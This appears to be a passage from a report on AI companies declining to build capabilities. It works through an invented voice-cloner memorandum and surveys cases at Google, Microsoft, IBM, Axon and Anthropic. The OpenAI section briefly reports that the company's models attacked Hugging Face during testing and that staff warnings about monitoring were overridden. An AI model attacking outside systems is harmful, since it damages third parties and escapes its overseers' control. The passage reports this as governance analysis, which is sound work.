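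The sum also leaves out changes in what people consider normal. If a respected company sells instant voice cloning, other companies will find it easier to do the same, and customers may come to expect it in every telephone. Estimating how much the release would speed up rivals captures some of this, but not the change in which products people consider acceptable. Nobody has a good way to measure that change, and putting a number on it would make a guess look as reliable as a fraud statistic. The team should instead describe the change in words and say which option it supports.

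### Ranges and break-even values

In the original calculation, declining was worse by $116 million, but that figure is much less certain than it looks. With a 30% share of use, no hastening and everything else unchanged, the net benefit of declining in millions of dollars is 25*L* − 18 × (16 − *L*), or 43*L* − 288, where *L* is the lead time in months. The measured gaps between open and closed models run from about two months to ten, which moves the result from $202 million worse to $142 million better. Declining becomes the better choice when the lead time exceeds 6.7 months, which is within the range that Barry reports for cyber ability.

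A break-even value gives colleagues something definite to disagree about. Few people at the company could say whether $116 million is right, but an engineer who follows the competition may well have a view on whether a rival is more or less than seven months away. The team can also calculate a break-even value for relative safety. With rivals four months away and a 30% share, building is the better option as long as the company's version would cause less than about $75 million of harm a month. The estimate was $60 million, so the safeguards could perform somewhat worse than planned without changing the answer.

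Varying one input at a time can still mislead, because the inputs often move together. A company with a very good cloner would probably win a larger share of use, but it would also teach its rivals more. So the team should also work out a few complete scenarios, including one by someone who wants to build the tool and one by someone who doesn't.

Conclusions that hold across a wide range of inputs deserve the most weight. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. In the model, moving some of the customers' share to safety research early on cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows. But the threshold that determines whether taking computing power from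 customers or from capability research sacrifices less is the same in both cases, so people who disagree sharply about the danger could still agree on where to take it from.

For the voice cloner, no such agreement is possible at a 30% share, because some plausible lead times favor building it and others favor declining. If the company expects fraudsters to ignore its product whatever its patients do, declining is better at every lead time from two to ten months, by $50 million at two months and $250 million at ten. The most useful next step for the team is therefore to find out which cloner fraudsters would choose, starting by asking the banks' fraud investigators.

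## Writing the recommendation and getting it decided

Once the banks' fraud investigators have answered, the safety team can write its recommendation. The memo should be short enough for the person deciding to read all of it, with the test results and calculations attached. It should also make sense two years later to a new product manager who wants to know why the company has no voice cloner, because the people who wrote it may have left by then.

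### What goes into the memorandum

The team first states what work the company would not do, precisely enough for a manager to check a project's plan against it. It then names the criterion it relies on. If one criterion is enough, the team should not add five more, because a product manager who gets six reasons will respond to the weakest and act as if the others had been answered too. Naming the criterion also lets later readers see what could change the decision.

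Each piece of evidence needs its own level of confidence. The team may be almost certain that a thief could remove the consent check but have little idea which cloner fraudsters would choose. A single rating of "medium confidence" for the whole memorandum would hide both facts.

Somebody who wants to build the capability should write the strongest case for it, or at least approve the wording. If the safety team writes that case, it will tend to pick a version it can answer. Once the product manager has signed that part, nobody can reopen the decision next month by complaining that the team ignored the benefits to patients.

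The counterfactual estimate summarizes the calculation of harm, benefit and delay as a range and a break-even value. The safer way to get the benefit needs a budget and a named person to run it. Without them, the team can't honestly claim that the patient has a substitute, because the company isn't offering her one.

Reopening conditions should be facts that people outside the safety team can check. The memorandum also needs a review date, because a condition can be met without anyone noticing. The team should base the date on whichever figure will go out of date first. For the voice cloner, that figure is the lead time, since a review after a year would come too late if a rival will launch in four months.

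Anyone who took part and disagrees, including safety team members who favour building the capability, should be able to record their disagreement and the reason for it. Once events have tested the forecasts, the company can check whose judgement was better.

### The voice cloner's memorandum

The figures, interviews and dates in this example are invented.

> *To the chief executive, from the safety team, 1 February*
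>
> *Work we will not do.* The company will not build a system that can produce new sentences in a person's voice from less than thirty minutes of that person's speech. The attached scope lists the data, training and purchases that this rules out, and the speech projects that may continue.
>
> *Criterion.* Most of the people who would benefit have a good substitute. The tool's purpose is lawful, and we do not expect enough harm to justify refusal by itself.
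>
> *Evidence.* Someone who stole the model could run it without our consent check or account monitoring (high confidence, because both run on our servers). About 80% of the patients who would use the tool could record their voices in a supervised session instead (medium confidence, from one clinic's records of 50 patients). Most fraudsters would choose a rival's cloner over ours (low confidence, from interviews with two bank investigators).
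>
> *The case for building, by the product manager.* About 4,000 patients a year would use the tool. About 800 of them can no longer speak for long enough to record a session, and cloning from old family videos is the only way to give them their voices back. A rival will soon sell a cloner with weaker safeguards, and we could win customers from it.
>
> *Counterfactual estimate.* We expect a rival's cloner in four months. Over 16 months, declining is better by about $100 million if every fraudster moves to the rival's product once it appears, and worse by about $116 million if 30% of them would use ours. The break-even share is about 14%.
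>
> *Safer alternative.* From April the head of speech products will offer supervised recording sessions through speech clinics, using $2 million of the cloner's proposed budget.
>
> *Reopening conditions.* We will review the decision if a survey of at least 200 patients finds that more than 40% cannot use the sessions, if bank investigators find that more than 14% of fraudsters would use our cloner even with the rival's on sale, or if another developer publishes the weights of a comparable cloner.
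>
> *Review date.* We will review the decision on 1 May, or two weeks after we learn that one of these conditions holds.
>
> *Dissent.* One member of the safety team would build the tool with safeguards, because 800 patients a year have no alternative and the evidence about fraudsters is thin. The product manager agrees with her.
>
> *Decision and reasons.* The chief executive will complete this section by 15 February.

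The recommendation depends mainly on the figure of 80%. If 40 of the clinic's 50 patients could use a session, the true share could be anywhere from about 67% to 89% from sampling error alone, and the clinic may see people unusually early in their illness. A chief executive who doubts the recommendation can therefore ask for records from more clinics. The calculation is less helpful because its result can be positive or negative, depending on which plausible assumption about fraudsters is used.

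### When to submit it

The team should submit the memorandum before the company buys data, assigns computing power or promises the tool to customers. Each of those steps gives somebody a reason to resent a refusal. A saleswoman, for example, may have already told a hospital to expect the tool in autumn. Colleagues also forget reviews, so it helps to require one before approving something the project cannot start without, such as the purchase order for the voice cloner's recordings. A by-product capability has no purchase order, so the company has to require the review before approving computing power for its next large training run. Because that model will not have been trained yet, the team must argue from what smaller models have done.

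Academic conferences review work much later. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. By then the researchers had already done the work, so the rejection could only keep the paper out of the conference.

Grant applications arrive early enough, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants gain little by volunteering what could go wrong.

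### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried a procedure that deals with both the lateness and the lack of frankness. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of professors examines AI research for risks to society. American universities already have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Most AI research therefore never reaches them. A large AI institute at Stanford agreed to withhold grants until researchers had completed the new review.

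Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also give principles for reducing those risks and show how their design follows them. The organisers added these last two requirements because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panellists from different fields read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply. Panellists comment anonymously in the first round so that they can criticise colleagues without damaging relationships. After as many exchanges with the researchers as it needs, the panel sends its recommendation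 to the institute, which makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for replies on all six large-grant proposals and ten of the small-grant ones. On 26 of the 35 small-grant proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

One exchange concerned models for analysing data from satellites and other remote-sensing instruments. The applicants acknowledged that an authoritarian government could use the models for mass surveillance, but thought their project added little risk because such governments could already collect the data they needed. This resembles the argument that a competitor will build it anyway. The panellists pointed out that the applicants' argument depended on an unproven assumption about what such governments would find attractive. They suggested gathering data on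 how people in each area were already being watched, then let the proposal through without requiring a reply.

The organisers surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and 23 of 35 answered. All of them said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made. One team was considering making privacy the main question of its research instead of a side issue. Another researcher couldn't act on the panel's comments about data collection because they already had the data.

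These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Researchers reported on themselves, a third did not answer the survey, there was no comparison group, and a few people had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues also designed the procedure they were evaluating. The most important result for a safety team is that the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, so the first year tested whether a review can improve projects but not whether it can stop one. The panel regarded a recommendation against funding as a last resort, and its members disagreed about how readily to make one.

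A company can still tie money to review, as Stanford does. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that firms could make permission to hire depend on a review. An AI developer would probably do better to make access to computing power depend on it, since a team can start training with the staff it already has. The company would have to go further than Stanford by telling reviewers at the outset that "do not build this" is an acceptable answer.

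### Who should decide

Letting the safety team make the decision has drawbacks, although the team knows the evidence best and usually gains least from a launch. It does not have to make up the lost revenue or answer the patients' letters, and people whose job is to look for danger will find some in most proposals. Departments that expect a veto will also bring their projects late or describe them vaguely.

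An executive can compare the voice cloner with the company's other uses for the money and can pay for the recording sessions the same day. Executives also face pressure from launch dates and sales targets, though this doesn't always decide the outcome. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

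Directors on a board committee can overrule the executives and have more reason to think about the company's position in ten years. But they meet only occasionally and mostly know only what management tells them. Outsiders can speak for people the company might otherwise ignore, such as victims of fraud. But they need access to confidential plans, may not understand the product, and don't bear the consequences if they wrongly block it. In practice, companies have let outsiders advise but not decide, as Axon did with its ethics board.

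For a proposal like the voice cloner, an executive from outside the product's department should decide in writing by a fixed date, and work should not start until the executive has decided. This lets the safety team delay a project for two weeks but not cancel it. If the executive rejects the recommendation, the board committee should receive the memorandum and the executive's reasons. When the worst outcome would be severe and irreversible, the committee should decide instead, after people with no stake in the project have checked the evidence.

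### Can safety staff say no?

Any such arrangement depends on executives listening to unwelcome advice and advisers keeping their jobs after giving it. Much of the recent public evidence on this concerns OpenAI.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no further security measures (quoted in Marcus, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses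 For Years* (2026) reports that staff concerns about the company's security date from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The two employees wanted better monitoring, a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a project, and they were still overruled because of a release date. But reporters rarely hear about warnings that executives accept. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra in August, which shows that the company sometimes chose caution too.

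OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety work raises the separate question of whether anyone clearly has the job of objecting. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said on 18 August that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

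There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its assessors may work far from the engineers who know the model. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into development teams for this reason. But no single team then sees all the risks, and it is harder to establish afterwards who should have objected. The engineers' managers may also want the launch that the specialist is questioning.

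Spreading the work out suits assessing finished models better than reviewing proposals. A biology specialist who works beside the engineers will notice a dangerous result sooner. But the voice cloner proposal belongs to none of the three subjects, so everyone could assume someone else was looking at it. A company organised this way needs one named person who receives every proposal and makes sure somebody reviews it.

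In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and OpenAI publicly defended them a week later. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

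The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak wrote that the company said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also feared that what the company said about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

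The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Neither account mentions a recommendation against building something. The episode can still discourage people from making one, because a cautious employee can see that dealing with outsiders about safety is risky, whichever account is right. A company can reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what its staff may show to an outside evaluator. The memorandum is a sensible place for this agreement, and the company's refusal to agree would be informative.

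### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised the White House that they would have internal teams, outside auditors and board committees. Their agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), also asks each company to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. The board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

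The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Besides forming the team and hiring the auditor, each company is to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to convene its board committee by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord morally binding and, Mascellino reports, said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

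The companies are writing their own minimum standards, so a safety team could use the January deadline to propose a control that requires a review of whether a project should exist before it starts. An auditor could then check each year that the review took place. Without such a control, an auditor who checks whether controls work will not consider whether a project should exist.

Embedded evaluators could notice a project earlier than a visiting auditor because they work inside the company. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some, and he wants legislation to require them. OpenAI has also promised to let outside safety monitors in, and the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise. An evaluator who can read project plans could learn about the voice cloner when its team has only requested recordings, and would not lose a promotion by objecting. The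 evaluator's agreement with the company determines whether the objection has any effect. At a minimum, the agreement should let the evaluator send the objection to the board committee without asking the project's managers.

### How the process fails

The most common failure is probably reviewing the capability too late. A review is too late if the memorandum contains test results from the company's own finished model, or if the meeting is about when to launch. The team should then stop calling its advice a recommendation against building, though it can still ask the company to withhold release or delete the weights.

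A refused project can also come back under another name. Six months after refusing the voice cloner, the company might receive a proposal for "personalised narration" from the same engineers, with the same recordings in the budget. A project split into parts is harder to spot. For example, one group might buy recordings of many speakers for speech recognition, another might train a speech generator that can follow a numerical description of a voice, and a third might ask to connect the two. A set of small projects that make little commercial sense separately is a warning sign. Reviewers will catch renamed and split projects more often if they compare data and training plans instead of relying on titles.

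Companies sometimes rewrite a threshold when a model reaches it. They can have honest reasons, since early thresholds were guesses and tests improve. But a change is a warning sign if it comes after a result and permits something the old threshold ruled out. OpenAI was rewriting its framework the same month it paused work with Astra. The timing alone isn't evidence of bad faith, because the new rules may be stricter. A company can avoid suspicion by applying the old threshold to the model that has reached it and the new one only to later models.

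Safety teams can also be at fault, by making a refusal that no evidence could reverse. If a survey shows that half the patients cannot use the recording sessions and the team responds by inventing another condition, its stated criterion was not its real reason. A permanent refusal is reasonable when the team objects to the capability's purpose. For a close call like the voice cloner, the team should be able to say in February what result would change its mind in May.

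A memorandum can spread the knowledge it warns about. To show that a biological capability is dangerous, for example, a team might explain which data would create it and which safeguards would fail. If a competent reader could start the project from the memorandum, it contains too much detail, and the risk grows with each added recipient. The team can move such details to an annex that only a few named people may read. But people can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, so at least one of those readers should be someone who wants to build the capability.

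Finally, another team may build the capability later, often without knowing that it was refused. Signs of this appear in ordinary records, such as an order for recordings of thousands of voices, a subscription to an outside cloning service, or an evaluation in which a general audio model starts to imitate the person speaking to it. Stanford's panel planned to re-examine its agreements with researchers every year, when they report on their grants. A company could likewise search its purchases and test its newest audio models for cloning at the review date. If one of those models can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, the company has the capability it decided not to build, and the safety team must turn to limiting access and monitoring use.

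## Product features that companies declined to build

Outsiders rarely see memoranda like the voice cloner's. They learn about such decisions from journalists, company announcements and, in Axon's case, advisers who resigned. In many of the known cases, the company had already built the capability and chose not to sell it, or had sold it and changed its mind. Only a few cases concern a feature that did not yet exist.

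### Vetoes at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In 2017, Microsoft set up a committee to review the ethics of new AI services, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) first reported several projects that these committees had stopped or restricted. The article draws on interviews with the companies' AI ethics chiefs, who had an interest in making the committees look effective but gave specific accounts.

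In September 2020, Google Cloud considered building an AI system for a financial company that wanted help deciding whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. In October, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. The system would have had to learn from past lending, so it could have repeated past discrimination against people of colour and other groups.

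Lemonaid then told the sales team to turn down every deal involving creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had caught up, though it said Google Cloud still hoped to build credit tools someday. The condition for reopening the decision is vague because it doesn't state how much bias would be acceptable or who would measure it. As far as Reuters reports, Google offered the client no alternative. The client could have gone elsewhere, since companies such as Upstart already used machine learning to assess borrowers.

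Also in 2020, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top Google executives and engineers blocked new services that read people's emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. The same reason applied to a service Google had offered since 2015, which classified photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. But customers were already using that service, and a second Google Cloud committee did not begin reviewing it until 2021.

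Microsoft developed software that could reproduce someone's voice from a short sample. Its Sensitive Uses panel, which included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, then debated the ethics of using it for more than two years. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said Microsoft had to balance restoring impaired people's speech against risks such as political deepfakes. The panel consulted the company's president and approved a full release in February 2021, under the name Custom Neural Voice. Microsoft verifies that the person whose voice a customer wants to copy has consented, and specially trained staff approve purchases.

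Microsoft therefore never declined to build the capability. It delayed the software's release, then released it with mitigations that did not bind anyone else. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public and acknowledged within days that people were misusing it.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board, a group of about 20 department leaders, declined because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, since nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. Manual checks offered the client nearly all the benefit with less risk, and other companies sold cameras for the same purpose. Six months later, IBM announced it was discontinuing its face recognition service.

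### Face recognition at Google, emotion inference at Microsoft

Google made a broader decision in December 2018, when it announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition for use in other companies' software "before working through important technology and policy questions". Google acknowledged that the technology could help find missing people, but said it wanted to avoid abuse and harmful outcomes.

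Kent Walker, the executive who wrote the post, did not say which questions Google wanted answered, or whether the police and the military could still buy the technology, as IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* points out. So nobody outside Google could tell when the condition had been met. In 2019 Google offered a narrower service that recognised celebrities for approved media companies.

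Google's decision did not keep face recognition from American police forces, because Amazon was already selling it to them. An article on Magzter took Walker's remark about "some other companies" as a jab at Amazon. Google may have had good ethical reasons, but it was also giving up a market in which a rival had a head start and was getting bad publicity.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face, a face-analysis service it was already selling, would stop inferring people's emotions, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* says that researchers the company consulted, both internal and external, raised concerns about privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across situations, regions and groups of people. Customers could also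 have used Azure Face to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft cut off new customers' access to emotion inference in Azure Face at once, but existing customers had until 30 June 2023, so the company took a year to stop selling a feature it no longer thought it should offer. It also kept the capability for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, by researchers who study the technology, points out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. For its other products, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment.

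### Axon's body cameras

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Its ethics board is the best-documented example of outsiders advising a company not to build something. When Axon set up the board in 2018, civil rights groups sent a letter asking it to declare some products "categorically unethical to deploy", above all live face recognition on body cameras (EFF, 2018). Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the board declined.

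Axon's AI ethics board had eleven members by 2019, from fields such as computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a four-step method. The board identifies a possible use of a product, looks for benefits, looks for costs, and only then considers how the product's design could improve the balance. If it finds no meaningful benefit, it stops at the second step.

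The board assessed three of the less controversial uses of face recognition: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting a few people on a local "most wanted" list. All three were more complicated than they looked. Members did not know how often officers take drivers to the station just to identify them, so they couldn't tell how large the benefit would be. Asking for the driver's consent would not help much, because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. The "most wanted" list could easily grow to include people wanted for minor offences, which account for most open warrants in the United States.

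The board also objected to claims that a system is "99% accurate", which mean little without details of the lighting, distance and camera movement. It preferred to discuss false positives (wrongly matching a stranger) and false negatives (missing someone on the list). For example, suppose a city's cameras scan 10,000 faces a day, five of which belong to people on a watch list. If the system finds four of the five and wrongly flags one stranger in 1,000, it produces about 14 alerts a day, ten of which identify the wrong person.

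The board concluded that face recognition on body cameras performed poorly under real conditions, and worse for women, young people and people of colour. It recommended that Axon commit not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. Axon could continue to work on detecting faces and following the same face through a video, which it needed for software that blurs faces before the police publish footage. The board acknowledged in a footnote that engineers could later adapt what they learned from this work. It would reconsider face matching once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. Even then, it would have to decide whether using it on body cameras could ever be justified.

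Axon announced its decision on 27 June 2019. According to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), the company decided not to *deploy* face recognition on its cameras, whereas the board had asked it not to *develop* face matching. In effect, Axon accepted a weaker commitment than the board had requested. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, later wrote that the company had continued "controlled, lab-based research" throughout.

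It is hard to know how much difference the board made. Smith had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board noted that a camera's battery could not have powered continuous face scanning for a whole shift. California's legislature was also considering a ban, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The board may have turned a temporary technical judgement into a useful public commitment, but it was not holding back a finished product.

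Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* objected to the focus on accuracy. Police forces bought body cameras so that the public could hold officers to account, and face recognition would turn the cameras into a tool for watching the public. More accurate matching would make that worse. Smith was confident that the problems of accuracy and bias would "get solved over time", after which he could lift a refusal based on them.

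### The Taser drone

The board's next major disagreement with Axon was over Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a small pilot in which the police would use it only where they might otherwise fire a gun. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot in May 2022.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University that helped run the board, later published the reasons. Members took seriously the chance that the weapon would save lives and had worked out safeguards in case Axon went ahead. The weapon should never fire autonomously, officers should first try to calm the situation, and police should need a legislature's permission to use it. But officers had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. A research review the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change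 how often officers use force. Most members thought some police forces would not enforce the safeguards, so Axon's willingness to write them did not change their votes.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, together with a network of AI-powered surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this use and had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it sometimes had.

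Smith believed the Taser-armed drone could save lives, and he compared drones in schools to fire sprinklers, which prevent or limit a catastrophe, according to The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023). A school under attack may wait a long time for the police. The ethics board members who resigned replied that the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and would distract people from better solutions.

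On the day of the resignations, Axon said it was pausing the project. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) quotes Smith saying that the project's announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". The public resignations stopped him, at least for a while, after the formal vote had failed to. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that by early 2023 he was announcing partnerships with drone companies at Axon's conference. Later that year, Axon bought a maker of military drones.

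### Axon returns to face recognition

In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) argues in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology has become much more accurate, that the rules for overseeing it are clearer, and that police forces need it. He describes the test as early field research, not a launch. He promises that a person will review every possible match and that the system will discard faces that don't resemble anyone on the police's list.

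The Edmonton list had 7,065 people on it, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Of these, 6,341 had warnings on file, such as for violence or carrying weapons, and 724 had serious warrants. During the test, officers did not see the matches, which trained staff checked afterwards, so a mistake could not lead to a wrongful arrest on the spot.

However, Axon had not shown that it had met the old board's conditions. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that the company and the police were going ahead without public debate. Axon says it consulted a newer ethics council, but the people who set the conditions in 2019 no longer had any say in whether Axon had met them.

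Axon used another company's recognition software. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identifies the supplier as Corsight AI, whose software Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using after an assessment warned of possible bias. A promise not to develop a capability does little if the company can buy it elsewhere, so the voice-cloning refusal also bans outside cloning services.

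Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had not received approval for the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. As of April 2026, they had not reported the results. Axon announced its newest body camera in October and advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, but Axon (2026) does not list face recognition among the camera's features. Axon's main competitor, Motorola Solutions, says it could also add face recognition to body cameras but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to proactively identify people. Motorola hasn't ruled out doing so later.

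### Pledges about weapons and surveillance

A company can also make a general promise about what it will not do, rather than a decision about a particular product. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. He said Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

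Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies should help build AI that supports national security. The revised principles call for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. This replaced a ban on some purposes with case-by-case weighing. American biology policy made the opposite change the following year.

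Hassabis and Manyika made a serious argument, since a democracy's army may need good AI to defend people. But they did not show that the original worry about weapons was mistaken. The competition had changed, and Google could drop its pledge on weapons without anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about use from the start. Fox News reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

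This was not a decision against building a capability, because Anthropic had already trained Claude and the military was using it. The ability that surveillance needs is a by-product of general skill, since a model that can summarise thousands of business documents can also summarise thousands of intercepted messages.

The Pentagon replied that military policy and the law already covered these concerns, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. This position is reasonable in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals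 court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the two courts ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Fortune (2026) reports that she found officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

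*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes appeals court judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The Pentagon worried that a company that forbids a use might later train the model to lose that ability. This reasoning matters for anyone who limits how a model is used. A company that sells a general model to a government should expect this suspicion, and should state in the contract whether it may change what the model can do.

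### Which reasons lasted

| Case | Main reason | What the company did | Did the decision last? | Did others offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, lending system | It could repeat past discrimination | Declined to build | In force when Reuters reported it in 2021 | Yes, Upstart among others |
| Google, new emotion-reading services | Expressions mean different things in different cultures | Blocked new services and later reviewed an old one | In force in 2021 | Yes, including Microsoft at the time |
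| Microsoft, voice imitation | Deepfakes | Built it, withheld it, then released it with restrictions | No, full release came in February 2021 | Yes, ElevenLabs among others |
| IBM, fever and mask detection | Manual checks were enough | Declined to build | Yes, and IBM later discontinued its face recognition service | Yes |
| Google Cloud, general-purpose face recognition | Possible abuse and open policy questions | Withheld it from sale | Google later offered a narrower service for celebrities | Yes, Amazon |
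| Microsoft, emotion inference in Azure Face | No agreed definition of emotion, and possible misuse | Withdrew it from general sale | Existing customers had to stop by June 2023. Accessibility uses continued | Yes, Amazon among others |
| Axon, face recognition on body cameras | Poor and unequal accuracy | Did not deploy it but continued research | Until a field test in December 2025 | Corsight supplied the software. Motorola abstained |
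| Axon, Taser drone | Police misuse that safeguards would not prevent | Paused after the board resigned | Smith was promoting the idea again by early 2023 | No reported rival |
| Google, pledge on weapons and surveillance | The purpose is harmful | Ruled out categories of use | Until February 2025 | Yes, other defence contractors |
| Anthropic, weapons and surveillance limits | Unreliable models and people's rights | Limited use of an existing model | Still in force in September 2026 | OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms |

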